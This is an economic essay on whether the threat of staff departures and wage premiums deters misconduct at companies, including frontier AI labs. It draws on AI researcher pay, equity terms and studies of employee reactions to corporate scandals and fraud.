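The battery maker in the earlier examples could replace an engineer for $100,000. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer and part of the team from his start-up, Character.AI. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT. Google structured the deal as a licensing agreement, so the money may have paid for more than people. Shazeer left Google again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

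Shazeer clearly had bargaining power, because Google stood to lose a great deal if he left, but that doesn't show he would have used it to protest against misconduct. 凤凰网's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026) relays Business Insider's explanation that researchers left Google that month mostly for money. They could get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, while Google was already worth more than $4 trillion and had less room to grow.

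In the wage model, scarcity raises v, the value of a worker's best alternative job, but does not change m, the extra pay that would compensate her for her employer's record. If m is zero, she will not penalise her employer for that record, however sought-after she is.

### The case for greater exposure

The case that AI developers are more exposed starts from the claim that very few people can do their central work. A recruiter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI hiring, said about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Only a few companies have enough chips for anyone to practise it, and one full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so universities can't simply train more people. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer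 DeepSeek, said keeping his team together was perhaps DeepSeek's only real challenge, according to 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*.

Recruiters benefit from making their candidates sound rare, but the pay on offer suggests that employers believe them. But the shortage covers only a small part of the workforce. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies in August 2026, of which just over 60 were in AI research and engineering and about 90 were in sales.

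These people can also change jobs quickly. California voids almost all non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a rival, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. British law is less favourable to departing employees. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly held some researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months while paying their normal salaries (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). According to the law firm Freshfields, terms of that length are ordinary in Britain, where the government has been considering a legal limit.

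A year-long non-compete discourages employees from leaving because a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes every few months. It protects the employer much less once someone has decided to go. DeepMind immediately loses that person's work and still pays their salary, though the non-compete delays the rival's gain.

Most people who leave an AI lab can do nearly the same job elsewhere. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki in Fortune (2026). A researcher who objects to one lab's conduct can therefore keep her speciality, and probably most of her pay, by joining another.

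The premise about motives is that many staff joined for a mission. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If people took a job partly because they believed such a promise, Frank's argument about respect implies they will want more money, or another employer, when the company breaks it.

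Anthropic seems unsure how many of its recruits feel this way. Fore reports that the company has been asking candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had told the company they would be unhappy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly worried about people joining for the money. Interview answers are poor evidence of candidates' motives, because candidates can guess what the company wants to hear, and some reportedly pay more than $4,000 for coaching.

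Finally, departures can come in groups. In January 2026, three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes reports within a day that at least two more researchers were leaving. When Jeff Dean left Google that August after 27 years, he took three leading researchers with him to start a company. Dean complained of the inertia of a large organisation, and Kahn and Goldman's sources mostly cited money. Neither case was a talent sanction, but a leader who left over misconduct could presumably take a team along too.

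When a researcher moves to a rival, the rival gains what the old employer loses, including knowledge of the "recipe" for training a model. The recipe includes how large to make the model, how to mix the data and which approaches have already failed. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text. ByteDance made rapid progress in the same area after he moved there in 2024. The law forbids leavers to take confidential files, and Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly extracting secrets from job candidates, but researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed.

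### The case for less exposure

A researcher choosing between two labs compares their pay and their records. She leaves if

m − m′ > w − w′

Here w is her yearly pay if she stays, including shares, and w′ and m′ are the same quantities as w and m for the rival lab. Suppose she would earn $5 million by staying and $3 million by moving, because her shares have risen since she joined. If m is $2.5 million and the rival has a clean record, she leaves. If the rival has also had a scandal and m′ is $1 million, the difference in their records is worth only $1.5 million to her, which is less than the $2 million pay cut, so she stays.

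The right-hand side of this condition is large for many people at AI developers because of their pay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times what Google disclosed before its 2004 listing, adjusted for inflation, according to Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, though a few very large holdings may account for much of it.

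How strongly shares discourage employees from leaving depends on the terms. Employees normally earn shares gradually, which is called vesting, and forfeit any unvested shares when they leave. OpenAI has relaxed these terms for new recruits, who used to wait 12 months for their first shares to vest. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December 2025 that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any shares, according to Nusca (2025) in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The change also means that someone who discovers in her third month that the company has lied about a safety test can leave without forfeiting all her shares.

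A lock-up stops insiders from selling shares for a time after a listing. Anthropic let its current and former employees, with some other insiders, sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. It is releasing the rest in stages over about a year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). People who resign keep their vested shares, so the lock-up doesn't tie them to their jobs, but their wealth still depends on Anthropic's share price. A former employee who publicly accuses the company of misconduct in December may be cutting the value of shares that she can't sell until February.

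OpenAI has not listed its shares yet. In *AI*, a newsletter on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI to do so in 2027. Until then, its staff depend largely on sales arranged by the company to turn their shares into cash. In one such sale, about 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*).

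Rivals can undo much of the hold that shares have on employees by paying them for what they give up. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers shares that turn into cash within months. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity to people thinking of joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Employees may also be freer to leave once they have banked enough money. Someone with $40 million in savings can afford to turn down a salary on principle, and Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures on the day the company listed. Shares are therefore probably most effective at keeping employees just before a large payout and less effective afterwards.

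The claim that there is no clean alternative concerns the other side of the condition. If a researcher minds every lab's record equally, m and m′ cancel out and only pay affects her choice, however angry she is. OpenAI's record includes the Hugging Face breach. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind has made it harder for its researchers to publish, particularly work that could expose weaknesses in its products. Critics of Anthropic argue that it let early staff and investors believe it would not push the frontier of AI capability, and then did so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company's filing played down the danger of its technology, but *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

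These complaints are not equally serious, and a researcher only needs an alternative whose conduct is better by enough to outweigh any loss of pay. Researchers with scarce skills can also start their own company, as Anthropic's founders did, but this has become harder. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion and still lost much of its founding team, partly because established labs could offer more cash and more chips. Someone who objects to every frontier developer has to give up the field's best-paid jobs, and few people will do that if the alternative pays a tenth as much.

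Some employees think they can do more good by staying. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that companies like Anthropic are building something that will destroy humanity's future. One argument for taking such a job is that the company will build its models anyway, and whoever took the job instead would probably care less about safety. On this view, a careful person can prevent some harm by taking the job and none by refusing it.

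Anyone who accepts this may see a safety failure as a reason to stay, since it suggests the company needs careful people more than she had thought. Her m could even be negative. The sorting argument gives her view some support, because a lab that loses its objectors may replace them with people who don't mind.

But the same reasoning could justify her staying at any lab, whatever it did, and it is convenient for someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares. Carlsmith acknowledged this risk. He planned to accept Anthropic's shares for the time being, but to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own.

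AI developers might be less exposed than other firms if the best models attract people whatever the company's conduct. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own approach, as well as money. Some also want to earn while they can, because they expect AI to automate more of their work. A leading lab can offer most of this, and each prominent recruit helps attract others. If cutting corners on safety helps a lab take the lead, that misconduct could make it easier for the lab to recruit. However, Axios also found that researchers consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly, although they disagree about which leaders would.

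### A lab that loses 20 people

The formula for the talent sanction adds up extra pay, the cost of replacing leavers and losses from unfilled posts. Suppose a lab promises two months of safety testing before each release, secretly skips it, and is found out. Twenty leaders of its most important research resign. To keep another 200 key staff, the lab pays each an extra $2 million a year for two years. Replacing each leaver costs $20 million, close to the retention offers OpenAI reportedly made. Leavers count as "irreplaceable" here if the next model is late until the lab has rebuilt the team.

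Suppose each month of delay costs $500 million in profit. For scale, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. The other figures are invented.

| Cost to the lab | Calculation | Six-month delay | One-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | 200 people × $2 million × 2 years | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Replacing leavers | 20 people × $20 million | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
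| Late model | months × $500 million | $3.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Talent sanction | | $4.2 billion | $1.7 billion |

The result depends mostly on the length of the delay. Doubling a six-month delay adds $3 billion, while doubling the cost of replacing each person adds $0.4 billion.

The length of the delay also determines whether the lab would keep its promise. Skipping the tests saves the lab two months, worth $1 billion. If the chance of exposure is one in two and the lab expects no fine, the expected penalty is $2.1 billion with a six-month delay but only $0.85 billion with a one-month delay. The lab therefore gains by keeping its promise only if the delay would be longer than about 1.6 months. Doubling the value of a month to $1 billion doesn't change the outcome in either case, because it makes skipping the tests more profitable as well as making the delay more costly. Stronger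 competition between labs therefore doesn't necessarily make the threat of resignations more effective.

The calculation also assumes that all 20 people would be willing to leave after exposure. If the chance that they leave is only one in four, and the lab loses nothing when they stay, the expected penalty from a six-month delay falls to about $0.5 billion and the lab cheats. The chance of a walkout has to be nearly one in two to deter cheating.

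Real cases give conflicting hints about whether losing staff delays AI developers. Google postponed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model partly because of low morale and staff losses, according to an Axios report that 万 cites. But DeepSeek finished its V4 model even though its technical report marks ten of its nearly 300 authors, all core researchers, as having left. Murati recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines in February 2025, and OpenAI was still among the leading developers a year later. Not all of those 20 will have been central to OpenAI's research, though, and they may not have left at the same time.

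### Which premises evidence can settle

Researchers could test most of these premises with job records, release dates and the terms of share awards.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Few people can do the central work | Labs that lose several research leaders release their next models on time |
| Many staff joined for a mission | Departures don't rise after a lab breaks a safety promise |
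| Leaders take their teams with them | Close colleagues of a departing leader are no likelier to go than other staff |
| Shares hold people in place | Departures don't rise when large awards vest |
| There is no clean alternative | People who leave after a scandal favour labs with better safety records |
| Capability attracts people whatever the conduct | A leading lab has more offers refused after a scandal |

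Anthropic's staged release of shares could help show whether employees leave because of money or because of the company's conduct. Its prospectus fixed several of the release dates in advance, including 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027, so no later scandal can have influenced them. If departures jump on those dates when nothing has gone wrong, the people leaving were probably waiting for money. Conduct is a better explanation if departures jump after a broken promise, when no shares are due for release.

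The belief that staying makes AI safer is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what a lab would have done without a particular employee. But employees who believe this could write down in advance what conduct by the lab would make them leave. If the lab did one of those things and they stayed, their colleagues would have reason to suspect they were staying for their shares.

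## Whether applicants and employees react to the misconduct itself

Harris Poll surveyed 3,462 American employees for the recruitment company CareerBuilder in May and June 2017. PLANSPONSOR's *Job Candidates Care About Employer Reputation* reports that 71 per cent said they would not apply to a company with bad press (79 per cent of women and 61 per cent of men). Only 6 per cent had ever left a company because of negative publicity.

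The 6 per cent probably understates how readily people leave, because many employees have never worked for a firm with a public scandal. Harris Poll also surveyed 2,369 hiring and human resources managers, and 26 per cent said their company had suffered negative publicity. If 26 per cent of employees had worked at such a company, nearly a quarter of them (6 in 26) would have left because of it. This is a rough estimate, and some people may remember leaving on principle when they left for more money.

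The 71 per cent figure probably overstates how many people would refuse a job. Telling a pollster that you would refuse is easier than turning down a real salary, especially if you have no other offer. Among the companies that had suffered bad publicity, 61 per cent reported fewer applications, fewer accepted offers or fewer referrals from staff, so about four in ten reported none of these.

### What job seekers did after a scandal

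In *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market*, the economists Salil Gadgil and Jason Sockin used Glassdoor records of which job advertisements job seekers clicked on. They took scandals from the annual lists of business misdeeds in magazines such as Fortune, but left out accounting fraud and product recalls, which can also suggest that a firm is in financial trouble. That left eleven scandals from July 2013 to March 2018, including bribery at GlaxoSmithKline, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, racial profiling at Macy's and Facebook's misuse of data.

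Clicks on a firm's job advertisements can fall because fewer people are looking for work that month. To allow for this, Gadgil and Sockin matched each exposed firm with two or three similar employers. Uber's matches were Lyft, Airbnb and Twitter, and Wells Fargo's were three other large banks. When someone clicked on a job at a matched employer, the researchers checked whether the same person also clicked, in the same week, on a job in the same occupation at the exposed firm, and whether that person started an application there.

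The table compares these rates with those in the four weeks before the scandal. It covers only occupations in which the exposed firm was also advertising, so a hiring freeze can't explain the fall.

| Weeks after the scandal | Change in clicks, from 4.3 per cent | Change in applications, from 1.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −0.5 points | −0.1 points |
| 4 to 7 | −0.7 points | −0.3 points |
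| 8 to 11 | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| 12 to 15 | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| 16 to 19 | no clear change | −0.1 points |
| 20 to 23 | no clear change | no clear change |

Clicks fell by about 12 per cent in the first four weeks and 16 per cent in the next four. Without the restriction on occupations, the initial fall was about 10 per cent. In their introduction, Gadgil and Sockin put the fall at 0.05 percentage points, but this must be a slip for 0.5, which is 11.6 per cent of 4.3. They also assign it to weeks 4 to 7, for which their results show a fall of 0.7 points.

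Applications fell by roughly a quarter between the second and fourth months after the scandal broke. The fall would have been nearly three times as large if 71 per cent of job seekers had refused to apply. Some job seekers had presumably not heard about the scandal. Applications were back to normal after five months, so either the people who minded had stopped minding or new job seekers didn't know about it.

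People with advanced degrees reacted more strongly. In weeks 4 to 7, their click rate fell by 1.5 percentage points from 5.1 per cent, a drop of 29 per cent. Among those who applied to the matched employer, it fell by 3.1 points from 6.9 per cent. But that smaller group's click rate had also been 1.4 points lower two months before the scandal than in the month just before it, so part of the later fall may be ordinary fluctuation.

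A scandal might also change who is looking for jobs. Gadgil and Sockin therefore followed people who clicked on the same matched employer both before and after the scandal. These people's clicks on the exposed firm fell by about 14 per cent, so at least some individuals changed their behaviour.

The main weakness of these results is that the click data cover only five firms: Facebook, Uber, Wells Fargo, Equifax and United Airlines. Each firm counts equally in the average, but their click rates started at very different levels. Over the whole period, about 11 per cent of those who clicked on one of Uber's matched employers also clicked on Uber, while the figure for Equifax and United was below 1 per cent. Uber therefore accounts for more than half of the average click rate, and a drop in clicks on Uber alone could have produced most of the overall fall.

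Uber's scandal was about sexual harassment, so an applicant who stayed away may have been protecting herself. She was still reacting to the misconduct, but her reaction is weak evidence of how applicants respond to misconduct that harms only outsiders. A researcher with an OpenAI offer had no such reason to fear for herself after the Hugging Face breach.

### Whether exposed firms pay more

Gadgil and Sockin also compared salaries that employees reported to Glassdoor, allowing for each employer's usual pay and for workers' occupation, education, experience, sex and state. In the 2019 draft, base pay at ten firms was an estimated 2.7 per cent higher after their scandals than it would otherwise have been. The confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 6 per cent.

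Workers with advanced degrees earned 12 per cent more after a scandal than their peers at other firms, and about 14 per cent more in the first year. Those without a bachelor's degree gained nothing. These figures come from fewer than half of the salary reports, because many people did not state their education.

This pattern would fit the theory that the people with the best alternatives get the largest premium, but the timing is odd. Gadgil and Sockin counted a salary as post-scandal only from the next calendar year. Uber's scandal broke in February 2017, so its first post-scandal salaries date from 2018, at least ten months later. By then job seekers had long since started clicking again. Uber might have been paying more to keep existing staff, but it had less need to do so to attract applicants.

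A later version of Sockin and Gadgil's study, *Caught in the Act* (2020), no longer reported this premium. According to the summary in Sockin's academic CV (2021), base pay and fringe benefits did not change after a scandal, while variable pay, such as bonuses, fell by 6 per cent. The least experienced workers lost the most. Employees also became less productive on average, and firms may have found it harder to fill vacancies.

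For someone who gets a tenth of her pay as a bonus, a 6 per cent cut in the bonus lowers her total pay by 0.6 per cent. That is a small drop, but a talent sanction should raise pay. The revised result seriously undermines the use of the 2019 draft as evidence that exposed firms must pay a premium. It fits the sceptics' view that the marginal worker asks for little or nothing extra, but it doesn't prove that workers are indifferent, because a firm short of applicants can leave posts empty or hire weaker candidates instead of raising pay.

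The fall in bonuses also suggests that the scandals did some financial damage, which Gadgil and Sockin had reduced but not eliminated by leaving out accounting fraud and recalls. In separate work on performance pay, Sockin found that bonuses rise and fall with a firm's results. The 2019 draft also cites a Wall Street Journal headline about Wells Fargo's weaker earnings after its scandal over sales practices.

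### How many more people leave

DesJardine and Briscoe studied turnover at 735 large American firms using job histories from LinkedIn. Penalties worth 5 per cent of a company's annual revenue led to a 3.93 per cent rise in turnover, according to Tuck School of Business. This rise is relative to the firm's normal turnover, so it does not mean that an extra 3.93 per cent of staff left.

| Normal leavers per 1,000 staff a year | Extra leavers if turnover rises 3.93 per cent | Extra leavers if turnover rises 10 per cent |
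|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10 |
| 150 | 6 | 15 |
| 200 | 8 | 20 |

A firm that normally loses 150 of every thousand employees would lose six more. *To Greener Pastures They Go?*, Briscoe's earlier summary of the research, reported a 4.7 per cent rise in departures across 761 firms, which would mean seven more. According to the news report *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026), departures rose by more than 10 per cent when a company committed a new kind of violation or broke rules in more states. Employees may dismiss a single offence as bad luck but find a range of offences harder to excuse.

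A penalty of 5 per cent of revenue is very large. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a penalty of 0.5 per cent would prompt fewer than one extra departure per thousand staff. But regulators often impose penalties long after the misconduct became public, and the employees who minded most may have left by then, in which case the figures would not include their departures.

For a representative firm in the sample, replacing the extra leavers would cost up to $10 million, on the common assumption that each replacement costs a year's salary. At $100,000 each, that is 100 people, about what a firm with 17,000 staff would lose at six per thousand. If the firm had revenue of $5 billion, the penalty itself would be $250 million, and replacing the leavers would add 4 per cent. A cost that small would change a calculating manager's decision only if the expected penalty were already within 4 per cent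 of the gain from misconduct. The estimate leaves out lost knowledge, which may well be worth more than a year's salary when an engineer leaves a project half-finished.

The employees who left came from every level of seniority, education and income. This fits poorly with Gadgil and Sockin's finding that highly educated job seekers reacted most, and with search theory's prediction that people with more job offers leave more readily. One possible reason is that job seekers lose nothing by skipping an advertisement, while a well-paid employee who resigns may give up shares or a promotion.

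DesJardine and Briscoe found signs that staff were leaving because of the firm's reputation rather than its finances or worsening conditions at work. Glassdoor ratings of culture and values fell as departures rose. But Briscoe acknowledged that when employees leave, "you don't know exactly what the motivations are". The financial motive is hard to dismiss. A company with a 10% profit margin loses half a year's profit to a penalty of this size, so its employees have reason to worry about their bonuses whatever they think of the offence.

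### Firms that lose staff without doing wrong

Job seekers also avoid, and employees also leave, firms that have done nothing wrong but are running out of money. The economists Jennifer Brown and David Matsa used records from an online job portal to study applications to struggling financial firms during the Great Recession. The firms received fewer applications, and the applicants were of lower quality on average, although Brown and Matsa often had to judge quality from where an applicant lived.

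Sweden has much better data on who leaves. Until 2009, nearly every Swedish man took military enlistment tests at about age 18. These measured problem-solving ability and included an interview with a psychologist to assess traits such as persistence and independence. *Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) linked the scores to employment records at 2,448 firms that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011, and matched each firm, five years before its bankruptcy, with a similar one that survived. Most of the firms were small, with 33 employees on average.

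As bankruptcy approached, men with scores in the top 5 per cent of their firm were 65 per cent more likely to leave than the average worker. To separate resignations from dismissals, Baghai and colleagues did not count anyone who later claimed unemployment benefit. They also used a Swedish law that makes firms with 11 or more employees lay off their newest staff first. The most able workers tended to leave before their turn to be laid off, which suggests they chose to go.

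Top staff who leave a firm before it goes bankrupt may do so because the business has no future, or may even cause the bankruptcy by leaving. To test this, Baghai and colleagues studied exporters whose foreign customers' currencies suddenly lost value. The shock hurt exporters in general, but only those with large debts became more likely to go bankrupt in the following years. Top staff were significantly more likely to leave the indebted firms than the others, which suggests that the risk of bankruptcy can drive them away even without misconduct.

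Firms that run short of money also get fewer applications and lose their best people first, so neither pattern after a scandal shows that workers object to the misconduct. A better test is whether a firm loses more people after a scandal than a similar firm whose profits fell as much for an innocent reason, such as a change in exchange rates.

The closest evidence that people react to the misconduct itself is DesJardine and Briscoe's finding that employees who left their firms favoured new employers with cleaner regulatory records. Someone who only wanted a secure salary would have little reason to check those records. The evidence would be stronger if these employees also preferred a clean firm to an equally profitable one with a bad record.

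Employees who object to misconduct may also stay for the money, which hides their objection. Pierce and Snyder, in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, argue that staff may stay longer at a dishonest firm when customers want the dishonesty. Such a firm is profitable, so it can offer higher pay and steadier work, and its employees can feel they are helping their customers. A frontier AI developer with a rapidly rising share price is more like this firm than like a bankrupt Swedish one.

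Some people leave because they fear for their own reputation. The University of Missouri's *Why do top executives leave companies?* reports that highly paid executives were more likely than others to leave after a shock to their company's reputation. Andrus, a researcher on the study, suggested that they leave to protect their standing in the job market, and that they can do so because other firms regard them as highly skilled. Such an executive might have stayed if the same misconduct had remained secret.

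### What employees complain about

Employees' reviews also help distinguish objections to misconduct from worries about money. Glassdoor asks reviewers to rate their employer overall and on pay, career opportunities, senior management, culture and other aspects of the job. In Gadgil and Sockin's 2019 draft, the overall rating fell by about 0.15 stars out of five in the three months after a scandal and was still down by a similar amount after seven to nine months. Ratings of culture and values fell by 0.14 stars at first and by 0.20 in the next three months, while ratings of career opportunities hardly changed.

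Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, matched Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2016 with announcements by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, about companies it had investigated for accounting fraud. Overall ratings fell by 0.32 standard deviations in the years after an announcement. Ratings of career opportunities, pay and leadership fell furthest, and ratings of culture fell less.

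After scandals at companies like Uber and Facebook, employees marked down the company's values rather than their career prospects. Employees of firms that had falsified their accounts, who had much more reason to fear for their jobs, complained most about prospects and pay. This difference is good evidence that some employees react to the misconduct itself. If scandals upset people only because they threatened the firm's income, employees at companies like Uber and Facebook should have marked down their career prospects too.

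However, the people who write reviews may change after a scandal. Gadgil and Sockin found that current employees posted 13 per cent more reviews and former employees 16 per cent more. Before the scandals, the firms' average rating was about 3.55 stars. If the extra reviewers gave an average of about 2.4 stars, they would account for the whole initial fall in ratings, even if nobody had changed their mind. This is plausible because angry people tend to post more.

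The share of reviewers willing to recommend their employer to a friend also fell, from about 56 per cent before the scandal to 46 per cent seven months after it. The same caution applies, but if the fall is real, a firm could lose recruits who would have heard about its jobs only from friends.

Zhou and Makridis attribute most of the long-run fall in ratings to the damage fraud does to a firm's reputation. They point out that ratings fell only slightly at first and then kept falling, whereas a fine or a drop in the share price happens all at once. Ratings also did not rise with share returns, and average salaries did not change in the long run.

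Zhou and Makridis's argument is weaker than it looks as evidence of a moral response. They say reputational damage is harmful because it hurts the firm's long-term performance, which employees can fear for entirely selfish reasons. Ratings also fell most among people with less education and less time at the firm, who were among the groups whose pay fell in the short run. Zhou and Makridis also cite Choi and Gipper, who found lower wages and more departures at fraudulent firms, and Kedia and Philippon, who found that firms shed staff when their false accounts are detected, so many of those who leave after a fraud may have had no choice.

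Employees who learn of misconduct before the public provide a better test, because they can react before any fine or fall in the share price. While the frauds were still secret, employees' overall ratings of their companies were already down by 0.20 standard deviations. The drop was concentrated among those best placed to know: older employees, those in the state where the company had its headquarters, and those likely to be managers. But companies often start falsifying their accounts when business is getting worse, so the managers may have been reacting to the company's decline rather than its dishonesty.

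Whatever employees' reasons for their ratings, the ratings helped to identify fraud. Zhou and Makridis ranked companies by their predicted risk of misconduct. A model using only financial data put 62 per cent of the fraudulent companies in the riskiest quarter, and adding employees' ratings raised this to 85 per cent. The exact percentages match 8 and 11 out of 13, so the test may have included as few as 13 fraudulent companies.

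Employees often keep what they know to themselves, or reveal it only anonymously. Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied three American states that, from 2019, stopped firms from using non-disclosure agreements to silence workers about unlawful conduct and strengthened protection against retaliation. Firms' average ratings fell by about 5 per cent, and reviews that mentioned harassment rose by 22 per cent. The conduct had presumably been much the same before the laws, but job seekers had known less about it. When few people refuse to work for a firm, the reason can therefore be that it has hidden its misconduct, and not only that they care little about it.

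### What changes when only the information changes

An experiment can avoid the problem of financial distress by offering everyone the same job and varying only what they learn about the employer. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) did this with real jobs on two online marketplaces, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment. Burbano wanted real choices because people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do, especially when the question is about helping others. The CareerBuilder survey has this weakness because it asked hypothetical questions.

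The 44 per cent cut in workers' bids came from Elance, where freelancers bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars. Someone who would have asked the employer, a real start-up, for $400 would ask for $224 after reading about its good works. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do tasks lasting a few minutes for a dollar or less, Burbano advertised for a company she had invented. There the message lowered the pay workers asked for only slightly on average, and the response came mainly from the best performers.

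The evidence that workers took the message as a sign of fair treatment also comes from Mechanical Turk. It is less clear why the Elance freelancers, who gave up far more money, did so. They might have accepted less to reduce the risk of not being paid, or simply because they liked the company.

If misconduct merely cancelled the Elance discount, bids would rise from $224 back to $400, an increase of 79 per cent. At the exposed firms in the Glassdoor data, base pay rose by only 2.7 per cent in one version of the study and not at all in the next. A likely reason is that freelancers know almost nothing about a start-up on Elance, so a single message can change their whole opinion of it. Someone applying to Facebook or Wells Fargo already knows the company's size, its pay and what it's like to work there, so a scandal probably changes their opinion less.

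The laboratory markets of Schneider and colleagues, where dishonest work paid more, are closer to misconduct, and no company's finances were at stake. But the participants had to give the dishonest advice themselves. An engineer who joins a firm caught altering test results usually faces an easier choice, because somebody else altered them and she may work on another product. An AI researcher whose employer breaks a promise about safety testing could be in either position. If she has to train the model that the company will release untested, she is much closer to the laboratory participants than someone who works on the company's advertising.

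## Whether the cost reaches the firm and changes its conduct

A scandal can badly hurt a firm's employees in the labour market without costing the firm much. Some lose their jobs and others find that their next employer distrusts them, though most of them had no part in the misconduct. Their losses give a calculating manager a reason to behave better only if the firm bears some of them.

### What employees of fraudulent firms lose

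The best evidence on who bears the cost comes from confidential US Census records of jobs and wages. *Fraudulent financial reporting and the consequences for employees* (Choi and Gipper, 2024) compared staff at firms that falsified their accounts with staff at similar honest firms. The fraudulent firms' employees lost about 50 per cent of "cumulative annual wages". *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud* (Walsh, 2021) reports that Choi tracked 362,000 people at about 150 firms involved in scandals between 1989 and 2008. Lower-paid workers lost most, although they were unlikely to have committed the fraud.

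The 50 per cent figure adds together losses from several years and probably expresses the total as a share of one year's pay. In an earlier draft with the same title, Choi and Gipper (2019) put the loss at 9 per cent, which was the average gap in each year during and after the fraud. The draft divided the fraud and its aftermath into nine yearly periods, and nine losses of 5 or 6 per cent come to about half a year's wages.

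Walsh instead describes the loss as half of what workers would have earned over the following decade. For someone on $60,000 a year, that would be $300,000 rather than $30,000. This larger figure is hard to reconcile with the draft, in which even workers at bankrupt firms earned at most 27 per cent less in any year. The draft used a different sample, of about 200 frauds and 414,000 workers, so the two versions would not agree exactly anyway.

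The 9 per cent estimate depends on what the researchers controlled for. It was 16 per cent before they controlled for downturns in particular industries, and 13 per cent before they controlled for downturns in particular counties. When they matched individual workers by age, education, experience, sex and earlier pay, the gap fell to 3.7 per cent, and most of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant.

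| Group | Yearly pay gap after the fraud |
|---|---|
| Firms that went bankrupt | 17 to 27 per cent |
| Firms that survived | 6 to 12 per cent |
| Places with few employers in the same industry | mostly above 13 per cent |
| Places with many such employers | 6 to 9 per cent, mostly not statistically significant |
| Lower-paid 90 per cent of workers | 8 to 13 per cent |
| Highest-paid 10 per cent | no statistically significant loss |

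The estimate in the last row is less certain than the others. With looser controls, the highest-paid tenth lost about 16 per cent a year. Some highly paid people may also have moved to states outside the data, so their losses would not appear. But it makes sense that they would lose less, because they can more easily move to another city for work.

Most of the loss comes from firms undoing their own over-hiring. A company that is faking growth needs to look as if it is growing. In the first year of a fraud, the workforce grew by 19 per cent, about nine points faster than at similar firms. Longer-serving staff left that year at a rate 3.5 percentage points above the 9 per cent seen elsewhere. Choi and Gipper suggest that executives replaced expensive employees with cheaper new ones, which raised the headcount without raising the wage bill as much. When the fraud came out, the firms cut jobs,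 and many people with similar skills had to look for work at the same time.

These losses are therefore a poor measure of the talent sanction's size. A firm that lays off people it never needed loses staff and saves their wages, but nobody has refused to work for it.

The people who stayed are more informative, because a firm that had to pay a wage premium would pay it to them. Compared with people who stayed at similar honest firms, they earned about the same just after the fraud, and 6.5 to 11 per cent less in later years. The firms may have had less money for training and promotion. These results add to the evidence against a premium from the revised Glassdoor study, which found no rise in base pay after scandals.

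### Stigma by association

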